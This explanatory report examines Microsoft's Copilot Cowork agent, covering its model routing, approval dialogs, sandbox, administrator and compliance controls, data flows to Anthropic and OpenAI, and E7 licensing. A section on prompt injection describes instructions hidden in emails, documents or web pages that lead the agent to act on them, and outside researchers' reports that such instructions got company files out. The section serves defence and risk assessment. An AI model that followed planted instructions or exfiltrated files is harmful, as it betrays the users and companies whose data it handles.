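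Decision-1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy across 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions in Microsoft's evaluation, and led in seven of nine categories. The benchmarks cover many kinds of decision, so they don't measure how often Auto picks the wrong effort level in Cowork. Too much effort wastes credits and time, while too little can produce a shallow analysis in a document that looks finished, and the user may not notice. For important work, it makes sense to set the effort by hand, which Cowork still allows.

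Microsoft has explained less about how Auto now chooses between Claude and GPT. It says Auto balances quality, speed and cost, and it links Decision-1.1 specifically to the effort setting. With subagents, Auto can also use several models within one task. The user may receive a report written partly by Claude and partly by GPT, under the direction of a model that Microsoft trained from Google's open model Gemma 4.

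### What happened to Cowork 1 and DeepSeek V4?

Microsoft announced the Cowork 1 model on 16 June and promised it "in the coming weeks". The company said it had trained the model further for Cowork tasks and that the model would handle everyday work at a substantially lower cost. Foley called it a "Microsoft-developed model", hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The model may have come from elsewhere. According to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*, Microsoft was considering a cheaper option for Cowork that would run on an adapted open-source model, possibly DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets others download and adapt its models. A company can fine-tune one, which means training it further for a particular job, and release the result under its own name.

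The project Axios described was almost certainly Cowork 1. Both accounts describe a cheaper, fine-tuned model due within weeks and work to reduce bias, an obvious concern with a Chinese model. Microsoft told Axios that any DeepSeek version would be optional and would run entirely on Azure, so customer data would stay in Microsoft's cloud. It said it would confirm its choice of model when the cheaper option became available.

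Five months later, Microsoft had not announced a release. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) still listed Microsoft's own models as "coming soon" on 23 September. By 17 November, the Copilot roadmap had listed nothing under the name Cowork 1. In its Ignite announcement that day, Microsoft offered employees a manual choice of models "from OpenAI or Anthropic", with none from Microsoft or DeepSeek.

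Microsoft considered DeepSeek V4, but there is no confirmation that Cowork customers ever used it. Microsoft may have dropped the model, delayed it, or begun testing it without an announcement, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

Microsoft uses its own models in other products. Kilo's *Microsoft’s MAI Routing Is a Signal for How Model Selection Settles* recounts a July post in which Nadella described sending some work in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot to Microsoft's smaller MAI models. Microsoft uses them when they match or beat the larger models at a particular task. Office tasks that run for an hour and combine many tools are harder for a model. In Cowork, Microsoft has so far tried to save money mainly by controlling how much work the expensive models do.

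### Is it still built on Claude?

The best evidence of what each company contributes comes from Microsoft's service for US government bodies, known as GCC. In March, Cowork could not run without Claude. In November, Microsoft brought it to GCC using OpenAI models instead, hosted in its government cloud.

For most other customers, Claude is still one of the two main model families in Cowork. If a company has its employees use Claude for every task, "built on Claude" is as accurate as it was at launch. But if the company selects GPT for everything, it is using a product that began with Anthropic's harness and may retain much of its design, but no longer needs Anthropic's model.

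## What limits what Copilot Cowork can do?

Copilot Cowork operates under the same limits whichever model it uses. It can access only what the user can access, it needs approval for certain actions, and its software runs in an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud. Administrators decide who can use it and with which plugins, and they can later review much of what it did. These limits do more to restrict what Cowork can access than to ensure that it acts correctly with that access.

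### The user's own permissions

Cowork acts as the user, so it can open a file or an email only if that person already can, according to Microsoft.

Cowork can still reach everything its user can open, which in many companies is more than anyone intended. A folder shared with the whole company years ago causes little trouble while nobody remembers it, but a search system can find it in seconds. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, called the lack of guardrails at Copilot's original launch "staggering" and recalled the AI "wandering across SharePoint", Microsoft's system for shared company files. The problem is older than Cowork, but besides quoting an overshared file in a chat, Cowork can put its contents into a slide deck and attach the deck to an email. Microsoft offers a weekly assessment that looks for overshared data, and each company then has to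 correct the permissions.

Some restrictions apply regardless of the user's permissions. For example, Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. It can delete emails and edit documents, though, so a bad instruction can still destroy information.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about encrypted files. According to its FAQ, Cowork can't use them even if the user has access. But according to its guide to compliance tools, AI products in general can return encrypted content if the user has the right to view and copy it. A company that wants to use encryption to keep Cowork away from certain files should first test whether it works.

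### Approval before actions

Microsoft's *Application card*, a document on Cowork's safety and known limitations, calls the approval system the product's "primary safety mechanism". The most detailed list of actions that need approval comes from the notice Microsoft sent to administrators for the March preview:

- sending an email or a Teams message
- scheduling, declining or rescheduling a meeting
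- editing or moving a file

Later documents give shorter lists of the same kinds of action. Cowork also shows a detailed card before it creates a mail rule in Outlook, which makes sense because a rule keeps acting on messages after the task ends.

Cowork requires approval mostly when something leaves the draft stage or changes. Searching and reading are not on any of the lists of actions that need approval, so Cowork can go through hundreds of emails and copy passages into a draft before the user sees a dialog. Microsoft therefore overstated the user's control when it wrote in its September overview, "You approve each action before it happens."

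The approval dialog labels actions of medium or high risk, and a "Show parameters" option reveals the technical details. "Don't ask again" allows the action and skips the dialog for similar actions during the same conversation. "Approve All", which Microsoft described in its April guide, grants all pending approvals.

A "Don't ask again" choice lasts only for the current conversation, during which the side panel lists it. This limits the damage from a careless click, but the damage within one conversation can still be considerable. For example, if the account manager selects "Don't ask again" when approving a short note to a colleague, and Cowork treats a later message to the customer as a similar action, that message goes out without a preview. The user has then consented to a type of action without seeing the particular one, although the *Application card* claims that approvals ensure no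 irreversible action happens without explicit consent.

### Tasks that start without the user

Approval is harder to arrange when a scheduled task runs while the user is away or busy. The user can watch the first run, but later runs seem to need fresh approval. Microsoft's compliance guide refers to the conversations that each scheduled run creates, and a "Don't ask again" choice doesn't carry over to a new conversation. If both are true, permission to send one Monday's report doesn't cover the next Monday's, which has to wait until the user approves it. Scheduled tasks therefore work best when they end in a draft or a file.

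Copilot Tasks, a similar Microsoft product for consumers, may instead ask for the necessary approvals during setup so that a recurring task can run unattended, according to Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks*. This is more convenient, but the user approves messages before they are written.

Event-driven tasks need an extra confirmation before they can run. Cowork drafts the automation from the user's description of a trigger, and the user then confirms it, according to *Copilot Cowork can now watch for you* (2026), an article by Braintree, a Microsoft reseller. By default, the automation drafts its work and waits for approval, but the user can loosen this for each trigger, so an employer can't assume that every automation in the company still does.

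### The cloud sandbox

The scripts that Cowork writes during a task run in its cloud sandbox, so a faulty script can't wipe the account manager's laptop or read files stored only on it.

But the sandbox must have openings, because a fully sealed agent could not read the mailbox or save a slide deck. Cowork's actions through those openings have real effects, and isolation does not prevent mistakes such as sending a customer the wrong price.

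Cowork uses the browser on the user's own computer, outside the sandbox. The employer's rules for Edge apply there, and they can block websites, allow only approved ones, or make some view-only. Edge's controls provide little protection if the employer hasn't configured them.

### What administrators control

Cowork is off by default. To allow it, an administrator has to turn on usage-based billing, and can then set spending limits and choose who gets access. Administrators can also let employees without access see Cowork and request it from inside the app. They can turn off individual models and browser use as well.

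Administrators have similar control over plugins. They can install a plugin for everyone, offer it to certain groups, or block it, according to Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*. Employees can't remove a plugin that the company has installed, but they can switch it off for their own conversations. Each employee has to sign in to the outside service personally, so a plugin for sales records should show a salesperson only the accounts that the sales system already lets them see.

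Before plugins enter its store, Microsoft checks the package, its skills and connectors, and whether it meets Microsoft's security requirements. Plugins uploaded directly for testing skip this review, so the employer needs to restrict who can upload them. Microsoft doesn't check the custom skills that employees write.

A plugin can gain new tools after an administrator has reviewed it. Many plugins connect to a server run by an outside company, and Cowork fetches the list of tools from that server each time it runs, so the company can add tools without publishing a new package. Removing a plugin takes effect only in new conversations, so an administrator who finds a serious fault should also have users cancel their running tasks.

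Collab365 Spaces recommends that companies start with one pilot group. The administrator sets the browser rules, credit limit and approved plugins for that group, runs one browser task, and checks that the approval and the log entry appear as expected. This takes an afternoon at most and would catch many mistakes that come from assuming a setting is on.

### Compliance tools

Large companies have to keep records, answer legal requests and protect confidential data. Microsoft sells tools for this under the name Purview, and most of them covered Cowork when it became generally available.

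| Tool | What it does | When it reached Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels | Mark material as, for example, confidential, and can restrict its use | 16 June 2026 |
| Audit log | Records who used Cowork, when, and which files it opened | 16 June 2026 |
| Legal search (eDiscovery) | Finds and preserves material for court cases and investigations | 16 June 2026 |
| Insider-risk monitoring | Flags signs that someone inside the company may be leaking or misusing data | 16 June 2026 |
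| Communication compliance | Looks for harassment, threats and sensitive information in prompts and responses | 16 June 2026 |
| Data lifecycle management | Keeps or deletes records after a set time | 22 June 2026, as scheduled at launch |
| Data loss prevention | Stops Cowork from using or passing on certain sensitive data | By 9 November 2026 |

Sensitivity labels have the most visible effect on everyday work. If Cowork writes a Word document from a file marked "Confidential", the new document gets the same label and protection. When it uses several files, the label with the highest priority applies. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook for this feature but not Excel, so the label on any spreadsheet Cowork makes is worth checking. Users can replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless their company makes labels compulsory.

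The audit log records events such as starting a conversation, uploading a file, running a scheduled request and adding or sharing a skill. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it can help a company find out later which files went into a leaked document. For browser tasks, Microsoft promises an entry for each task, which may not be enough to reconstruct what Cowork did on every page.

Legal searches can cover more of an employee's Cowork use than some employees may expect. Microsoft stores Cowork conversations in the user's mailbox, where the employer's investigators can find the full text. They can also retrieve the files Cowork created, the files the user uploaded, and the wording of scheduled requests. If an account manager asks Cowork for a blunt assessment of a customer, a court might one day read that assessment.

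Insider-risk monitoring looks for patterns, such as an employee repeatedly trying to reach protected material through AI. It initially hides users' names from analysts. The release log of 16 June listed it both as working and as coming soon, but Microsoft's main announcement that day included it among the tools already available, and the company's compliance guide describes how to use it.

### Has data loss prevention arrived?

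The main gap in June was data loss prevention, which Microsoft listed as "coming soon". In September, Microsoft (2026) planned to release a preview that month and make the feature generally available in October. Hoitingh (2026) reported in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* on 9 November that the same policies now covered both Copilot and Cowork.

An administrator can use these policies to stop Cowork from responding to a prompt that contains sensitive data, such as credit card numbers. The policies can also stop it from sending such data in a web search or using files and emails with certain labels. A single policy can't restrict both prompts and web searches, so a company that wants both restrictions would need two policies.

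Data loss prevention still has two large gaps. It does not scan files that a user uploads directly into a prompt, and its rule for stored files depends on labels, so it misses an unlabelled spreadsheet of customers' bank details. Microsoft plans to cover unlabelled sensitive files and emails in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026), but Hoitingh advises treating dates on Microsoft's roadmap as planning signals, not commitments.

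### Cowork and Autopilot

Cowork has no identity of its own, so any email it sends comes from the user. *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026) describes Autopilot, an always-on agent that instead works under its own account, with a named person as its manager.

A company can give an agent with its own identity less access than the person it works for. An Autopilot that follows up on unpaid invoices needs the invoices and a mailbox, but not its manager's personnel files. A separate identity also makes records easier to read, because the agent's actions appear under its own name. However, it gives the company one more account to look after. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that this raises the question of who owns each one. Naming a manager formally answers that question, but the manager still has to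 pay attention to what the agent does.

Microsoft (2026) now argues that every agent needs an identity and the right access. Cowork's simpler arrangement is reasonable while the user is following the task, since they asked for the work and can stop it. It is harder to justify for event-driven tasks, where Cowork may use all of the user's access in response to a message they have not read yet.

### Prompt injection

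Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads during a task, so that the agent follows them. An email, a shared document or a web page may be enough, and the attacker doesn't need a password.

The attack is possible because the account manager's request, the customer's emails and the contents of a spreadsheet all reach the model as text in the same input. People can usually tell that a sentence in a supplier's brochure is not an instruction from their boss. Models have become better at telling the difference, but they still make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying different wording.

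An agent such as Cowork is particularly exposed to data theft because it can read private files, takes in outside material and can send messages. An attacker would have little to steal without the files, would struggle to reach the agent without the outside material, and could not get the data out if the agent had no way to send it. Preparing for a customer meeting involves all three, since Cowork reads the customer's emails, opens internal files and may write back.

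The user's permissions don't stop this kind of attack, because Cowork is allowed to open the files it is tricked into using. Microsoft warns people who use Cowork with personal accounts that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and that they are responsible for what it does on their behalf. It also advises watching the results closely. The *Application card* describes tests of whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people or acting without approval, but it gives no scores.

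Outside researchers reported twice in 2026 that planted instructions could get company files out despite Cowork's limits. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discussed the first report in May, and the status of that problem is unclear. The second report came from PromptArmor, whose findings of 24 June Microsoft had mitigated by 19 August.

Fixes like this block one route for data to leave, but the model may still follow other planted instructions, so companies can expect more such reports.

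A more general defence would be to stop the agent from reading material that strangers can write. Microsoft (2026) is testing a control that stops Copilot from using emails from outside or untrusted senders, and plans to make it generally available in June 2027. The notice lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat but not Cowork. Even if Microsoft extends the control to Cowork, many companies will find it hard to use, because tasks like the account manager's briefing depend on emails from customers outside the company. The control would better suit internal work, such as a monthly budget review.

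### Can one person approve all of this?

Approval works well when a user is running one task and knows what the result should look like. The account manager will probably notice if a draft email is addressed to the wrong customer or has the wrong file attached.

Confirmation dialogs are less useful for catching mistakes inside the result. The dialog for an email shows the recipients and the text, but if Cowork used last quarter's figures in an attached analysis, the user would have to open the analysis, and perhaps the source spreadsheet, to find out. Microsoft calls this problem overreliance and warns that people accept wrong or incomplete output mainly because the mistakes are hard to see.

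Running many tasks at once makes both problems worse. Microsoft has promoted the idea of having a dozen in progress together. If each needed four approvals, the user would face 48 dialogs. Reviewing them for half a minute each would take 24 minutes, and half a minute is hardly enough to read a long email properly, let alone its attachments. At five seconds each, the user would finish in four minutes but check very little.

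Several of Cowork's newer features give users more to review without giving them more time to do it. Event-driven tasks produce drafts that the user did not ask for that day. Suggested tasks make it easier to start work, and subagents let Cowork finish each piece sooner. The obvious ways to keep up are "Don't ask again" and "Approve All", which busy people are the most likely to use.

Approval also affects who gets the blame. Microsoft tells employers to make sure users understand they are responsible for reviewing and approving Cowork's actions. This is fair when users have had a real chance to check, but less fair when an employer expects someone to supervise a dozen tasks between meetings and then treats every approval as a considered decision.

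The risk labels help a little, because a user who can't read everything can start with the actions marked high. The account manager could also use "Don't ask again" for moving files but approve each customer message separately, and leave event-driven tasks on their default of producing drafts. Where a mistake would be serious, running fewer tasks at a time is more reliable. Microsoft advises against using Cowork where the result has to be right without human review, such as in legal filings and medical decisions.

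## Where does company data go when an outside model does the work?

When Copilot Cowork uses Claude, it sends parts of a company's emails and files out of Microsoft's systems to servers that Anthropic runs. Microsoft's contract with the customer still covers the data there. Microsoft runs some of OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI runs others itself. Where the data goes also depends on the customer's location, and the default settings for European customers will change on 9 December 2026.

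### What leaves the tenant

Suppose the account manager asks Cowork to prepare the customer meeting and Claude does the work. The harness and the files are in Microsoft's cloud, but Claude runs outside it. The harness therefore has to send Claude everything it needs for the task: the request, the emails that Work IQ found, the summary of the last meeting and the relevant part of the usage spreadsheet. It also sends Claude the result of each later step.

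A long task can send Anthropic far more data than its output contains. If Cowork reads forty emails to write a one-page briefing, Anthropic's servers process all forty, including those that contribute nothing to it. The original files stay where they are, and some of their contents may not be sent to Anthropic. For example, if Cowork writes a script to add up 50,000 rows of usage data, the script runs in Microsoft's sandbox, and Claude may need only the totals.

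Berry (2026) reported for the research firm Directions on Microsoft that the data goes from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States (*M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, June update).

### Whose contract applies

A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. The customer deals with Microsoft, which has its own contract with the subprocessor.

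Microsoft distinguishes this arrangement from two others. Some models run on Azure under Microsoft's control, and for these it promises that "Data does not leave Microsoft." Other models come from independent processors, which handle data under their own terms. Customers can't rely on Microsoft's data-protection terms in a complaint about an independent processor.

Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026, two months before Microsoft announced Cowork. Until then, a company that wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft now applies its own Product Terms and its Data Protection Addendum, the part of the contract that governs customer and personal data. It also extends to Claude its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. European companies that had accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again.

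*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) states that customer data is not used to train generative AI foundation models. Subprocessors may use the data only for the services Microsoft hired them to provide. Those services include troubleshooting and help with building product features, so they can go beyond a customer's own tasks. A company with strict rules on data use may want to ask Microsoft what that help involves.

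### Models that keep the data

Different terms apply to some of Anthropic's most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* sets out the periods from Microsoft's July documentation:

- Anthropic keeps most prompts and outputs for up to 30 days.
- If its safety classifiers flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years.
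- It can keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

Anthropic does not train models on this data without the customer's express permission. But it acts as an independent processor for these models, so if an administrator enables one, the company's agreement with Microsoft does not cover that work. The models are off by default everywhere. Microsoft had reservations about the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

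Fable 5.2, which Microsoft added in November, may be subject to special data rules. Microsoft names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only as examples of models with such rules, and Anthropic's page about these models also mentions Fable 5.1 and 5.2. An administrator should check which terms apply before letting employees choose Fable 5.2 for customer work.

The separate "data retention" label implies that Anthropic does not keep data from its other Copilot models in the same way, but it does not guarantee immediate deletion. Microsoft states in its list of subprocessors that these companies "may process, store, or otherwise access" customer data.

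### The EU Data Boundary

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual promise to store and process European customers' data within the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The promise goes further than the law requires, but Microsoft still transfers some data out in limited circumstances. Everywan points out that the promise also excludes customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for keeping data in several regions.

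When Cowork launched in March, Claude was outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary. A European company's files stayed in Europe, but Claude processed their contents elsewhere. Microsoft therefore left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Because Cowork then ran only on Claude, a German company had to give up either Cowork or the promise of European processing.

On 5 November, Lamanna announced that Claude would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026, including for Cowork. The post said Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA, but administrators could enable it. Microsoft soon changed the default. On 9 December it will turn Claude on for all users in tenants that have never chosen a setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Claude will stay off where administrators have already turned it off,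 and other administrators can turn it off later.

The change could surprise companies that had allowed Claude only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft introduced that narrower setting in the spring. It was on by default in many European tenants, and from 4 May it sent Excel and PowerPoint data outside the boundary for processing, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. Microsoft is now retiring the setting. Tenants that use it will move to "All users" on 9 December unless an administrator chooses another option, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). If a company has turned on Cowork, Claude could then become available there too, even if an administrator had chosen the narrower setting to keep Claude away from mailboxes.

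Lamanna's post does not name the European data centres or the company that will run them. Their location alone would not determine who handles the data. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers of Foundry, Microsoft's separate service for developers, could already choose a version of Claude "Hosted on Azure" in July, but Anthropic was still the independent processor for it.

### The UK, governments and Australia

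Microsoft will turn Claude on for UK tenants on 9 December unless administrators have chosen otherwise, and Anthropic will process the data in the US rather than in Europe, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

| Customer | Claude by default before 9 December | Claude by default from 9 December | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
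| US and most other commercial customers | On | On | Mainly the US |
| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Moving into the EU Data Boundary during December |
| UK | Off | On | US |
| US government clouds | Not available | No change announced | Not applicable |

Microsoft said early in the year that Claude had no certification under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Government tenants had no setting to turn Claude on, so the government version of Cowork runs on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

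Microsoft has offered to process ordinary Copilot requests within Australia since late 2025. That offer doesn't cover Claude, which is on by default there, so data from a Cowork task that uses Claude can leave the country, according to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*. An Australian company that chose Copilot for its local processing would have to turn Claude off to keep that protection.

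### Two ways to run an OpenAI model

Until July, Microsoft ran all of Copilot's OpenAI models on Azure, and OpenAI did not handle the customer data. GPT-5.5, the first OpenAI language model in Cowork, worked this way.

Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of subprocessors on 23 June and began offering models on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 9 July, starting with GPT-5.6. The setting for these models was off at first, but Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that the setting would turn on automatically on 24 July unless they selected "No users".

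Both versions come under Microsoft's data-protection terms. *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026) lists the differences between them, including four common forms of security and compliance assurance that OpenAI's own infrastructure lacks.

| | Microsoft runs the model on Azure | OpenAI runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Boundary | Included | Included, with exceptions |
| Promise to process data in one country | Applies where Microsoft offers it | Does not apply |
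| US government clouds | Available | Not available |
| SOC 1 Type 2, HITRUST, PCI DSS and FedRAMP High | Supported | Not available |

OpenAI also offers Microsoft "zero data retention" for the interface that some Copilot features use, subject to limitations in OpenAI's own documentation.

GPT-5.6 is available both on Azure and through OpenAI as a subprocessor, so the model's name does not show who runs it. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, found it unclear how Copilot's model menu would distinguish the two versions. An administrator who wants only the Azure version can select "No users" for OpenAI as a subprocessor. The Azure models will keep working, although some Copilot features may disappear.

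The 24 July default did not apply to everyone. Government tenants never received the setting, and some customers received a different notice that described OpenAI's models as opt-in. Jain believes Microsoft sent the second notice to customers such as those with strict compliance needs. EU customers as a whole do not appear to have been exempt. Wortell's *OpenAI becomes a subprocessor in Microsoft 365* warned a Dutch Microsoft partner's customers about the same date. Microsoft may have felt able to include Europe because OpenAI's models, unlike Claude at that point, were already inside the EU Data Boundary.

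### The same task in Munich and Chicago

In a hypothetical example, two machine-tool makers, one in Munich and one in Chicago, have turned on Cowork and left their settings for outside models unchanged. Both received the standard notice about OpenAI. An account manager at each company asks Cowork to prepare the same kind of customer meeting.

For an account manager in Chicago, Cowork can use Claude, OpenAI's models on Azure, and the models OpenAI runs itself. If Cowork uses Claude, the customer's emails go to Anthropic's servers, mainly in the US. If it uses GPT, they go to Microsoft or OpenAI. The account manager can choose between Claude and GPT but may not be able to tell which company is running GPT.

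Claude is still off in Munich on 5 December. Cowork can use OpenAI's models, which process data inside the EU Data Boundary, with some exceptions. If OpenAI runs the model, the data may leave Germany for another European country.

Since the government version of Cowork runs without Claude, the Munich company's version probably can too. But Microsoft's overview of AI subprocessors describes Cowork as using Anthropic's models, so the company should try a full task without Claude before relying on that setup.

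From 9 December, the Munich company's employees will also have Claude by default. Anthropic may then process the customer's emails even though nobody at the company decided this. Processing should happen inside the EU Data Boundary once Microsoft completes the move. A company that can't accept even a short period of processing elsewhere should keep Claude off until Microsoft confirms that the move has reached its tenant.

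The location matters under European privacy law. The German law firm Heuking's *Anthropic Claude in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic was not certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which makes it easier to send personal data to certified American companies. A transfer to an uncertified company needs another legal basis, usually standard contract clauses. Processing the data in Europe should reduce this problem for the Munich company, but the company would still have to ask whether anyone outside Europe can access the data.

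### Does the data stay inside a "trust boundary"?

Microsoft's descriptions of Cowork can make it sound as if company data never leaves Microsoft's control. ilyagrebnov wrote in June that data sent to GPT-5.5 "stays within Microsoft's trusted cloud". This was accurate for GPT-5.5, because Microsoft hosted it on Azure.

In Chicago, the account manager's data passes to Anthropic, and from 9 December the same can happen in Munich. The European move changes where Claude processes the data, but Microsoft has not said that it will take over the processing from Anthropic. "Trust boundary" is therefore accurate for Cowork only if it means Microsoft's contract, which covers data sent to Anthropic or OpenAI, except when the model is Fable 5.

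Berry advises companies with open questions about Anthropic to disable it until they have answers. Everywan warns against doing so by reflex, because employees lose useful features. The subprocessor terms are probably enough for a company that already trusts Microsoft to choose and supervise its suppliers. A company that has promised its customers that only Microsoft will handle their data should select "No users" for both Anthropic and OpenAI, then check that Cowork can still do the work on the models Microsoft hosts.

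## What is Microsoft 365 E7, and what does $99 buy?

Microsoft 365 E7 is a subscription that combines the office software, Copilot, Microsoft's main security tools and a system for supervising AI agents. Microsoft announced it on the same day as Copilot Cowork and put it on sale on 1 May 2026, at $99 per user per month. The price includes the Copilot licence that Cowork requires, but Microsoft bills separately for the work Cowork does.

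### The four parts

The largest part is Microsoft 365 E5, the top version of the office subscription before E7. It includes the office programs, Defender for stopping attacks, Intune for managing computers and phones, and the Purview compliance tools. In mid-2026 Microsoft added more device-management tools to E5, including remote help for employees with computer problems, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft 365 E7 licensing guide*.

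The second part is Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the third is the Entra Suite. Entra is Microsoft's system for checking who is signing in and controlling what they can open. The suite adds tools for managing access over time, reaching a company's internal applications from outside, and applying company rules to internet traffic. For example, if an account manager changes departments, the company can use the suite to withdraw their access to the sales system.

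The fourth part, Agent 365, is the system for supervising agents and the only part that was entirely new in May.

Government customers had to wait for their version, G7. Microsoft planned to offer it to organisations in its GCC government cloud from 1 October and had given no date for a version for schools and universities, according to Miller's (2026) report for Directions on Microsoft, *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*.

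### What two buyers would pay

When bought separately, E5 costs $60, Copilot $30, the Entra Suite $12 and Agent 365 $15. Kahn calculated the total as $117 in March, which makes E7 $18 cheaper.

E5 cost $57 until 1 July, so for E7's first two months the parts added up to $114 and the saving was $15. Companies that already have E5 also seem to pay less for the Entra Suite. A footnote in schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 E7* reads "$9 for E5 customers", apparently about the suite. This would explain why Miller puts the saving at $15 even after the July increase.

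The table compares a company that already pays for E5 and Copilot with one that has only E5.

| Per user per month | Has E5 and Copilot | Has only E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | $90 | $60 |
| Extra cost of E7 | $9 | $39 |
| List price of the parts it would gain | $27 | $57 |
| Price of those parts with Entra at $9 | $24 | $54 |

Both companies save the same amount, but they face different decisions. If the first wants only Agent 365, adding it would bring the bill to $105, while E7 costs $99. If it wants only the Entra Suite at $9, it pays $99 either way, so E7 in effect includes Agent 365 for free. If it wants neither and has 5,000 employees, E7 would cost it an extra $540,000 a year for software it doesn't use.

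The second company mainly has to decide whether it wants Copilot, which accounts for $30 of the $39. If its employees wouldn't use Copilot, it could add the Entra Suite and Agent 365 to E5 for $24 instead of buying E7. If they would use Copilot but not the other two, it could buy E5 and Copilot for $90. For 5,000 employees, moving from E5 to E7 costs $2.34 million a year. A company can also buy E7 for some employees and keep the rest on E5.

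In early December, Microsoft still listed E7 at its launch price of $99, with an annual commitment. A version without Teams costs $90.45. E5's price rose in July, so the price difference between E5 and E7 shrank from $42 to $39.

Companies can now buy Copilot, one of the parts of E7, without a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). A company that wants only the assistant therefore has less reason to consider a bundle.

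### Does E7 include any use of Cowork?

No. Each Cowork task uses Copilot Credits, which the company pays for on top of the $99, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*.

The licence covers Copilot's ordinary chat, its features in Word and Excel, and built-in agents such as Researcher. An account manager with E7 can therefore ask Copilot to draft a customer briefing in Word at no extra charge, but handing the whole meeting to Cowork costs extra.

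In the spring, buyers could easily have expected their licence to cover some Cowork use. Microsoft had said in March that the Copilot licence would include some, and Spataro told Kahn that "customers want per user right now". In late April, Nadella was telling investors that every product Microsoft sold per user would "become a per-user and usage business". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft explains value of E7 usage-based pricing* reported then that the E7 licence would cover a base level of use and that further use would be metered. In June, Microsoft put all Cowork tasks on usage-based billing.

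Besides Cowork, companies pay extra when their own agents use Work IQ to search Microsoft 365 data, and for many agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them. In *Understanding M365 E7*, Shelton (2026) objects that E7 includes none of these metered services, although they are "required to do the work that E7 is sold to enable". This is a fair criticism of a bundle that Microsoft markets to companies adopting agents, but a company that mostly wants chat and help with documents may never need these services.

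### How Agent 365 works

Spataro told Kahn that the idea for Agent 365 came from noticing that companies could manage agents with the tools they already used for employees. For example, an agent with an email address receives spam and phishing messages and may reply to them. Miller points out that Agent 365 is more a set of features in Entra, Purview and Defender than a separate program.

Suppose a human resources department builds an agent that answers employees' questions about leave. The agent appears in the Agent 365 registry, where administrators can see how much people use it. Like an Autopilot, it can have its own identity in Entra, so the company can let it read the leave policy but not salaries or medical records.

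Administrators then use monitoring tools to watch the agent. If it starts opening files unrelated to leave, the tools can flag it and the company can block it. *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, 2026) groups these functions under the headings "observe", "govern" and "secure".

Agent 365 also covers agents that use a person's access, as Cowork does. Microsoft does not list Agent 365 as a requirement for Cowork, so a company can use Cowork without paying for Agent 365. Miller reports that employees need an Agent 365 licence if agents work directly on their behalf, and expects Microsoft to define more precisely who else needs one.

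In March, Microsoft said Agent 365 could manage agents made with other companies' software. In November, it added direct connections to platforms run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Databricks, Salesforce and others, so a company that uses both Copilot and Claude could now see agents from both in one place. Microsoft promised "visibility" into these platforms, which may not include the power to stop an agent there. A company that needs to block agents on Salesforce may want to test this first.

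The same update added controls over the tools agents use, including plugins and skills. It also strengthened the limits on agents that run on employees' computers. Windows can now run such an agent in what Microsoft calls an execution container, which restricts what the agent can do on the machine. Another new feature tracks AI spending by user, agent and model, and lets administrators set limits.

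Microsoft also began testing a feature that estimates the value of Cowork's output. It estimates how long a person would usually take to do the tasks, then works out Cowork's share. The result depends heavily on the time estimate. If the feature estimates four hours for a briefing that the account manager normally writes in 90 minutes, the reported saving will be far too high.

### What does a count of 500,000 agents show?

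Microsoft uses Agent 365 itself, and in March it reported that it could see more than 500,000 agents inside the company. The most widely used helped with research, coding, sales information, sorting customer requests and human resources questions. Over the previous 28 days, agents had produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees.

The two figures suggest that most of the agents were idle. If every response on a given day came from a different agent, only about 13% of the agents would have responded. The real share was probably lower, because popular agents answer many questions. Some agents may work in the background without producing responses, but Microsoft gave no figure for them.

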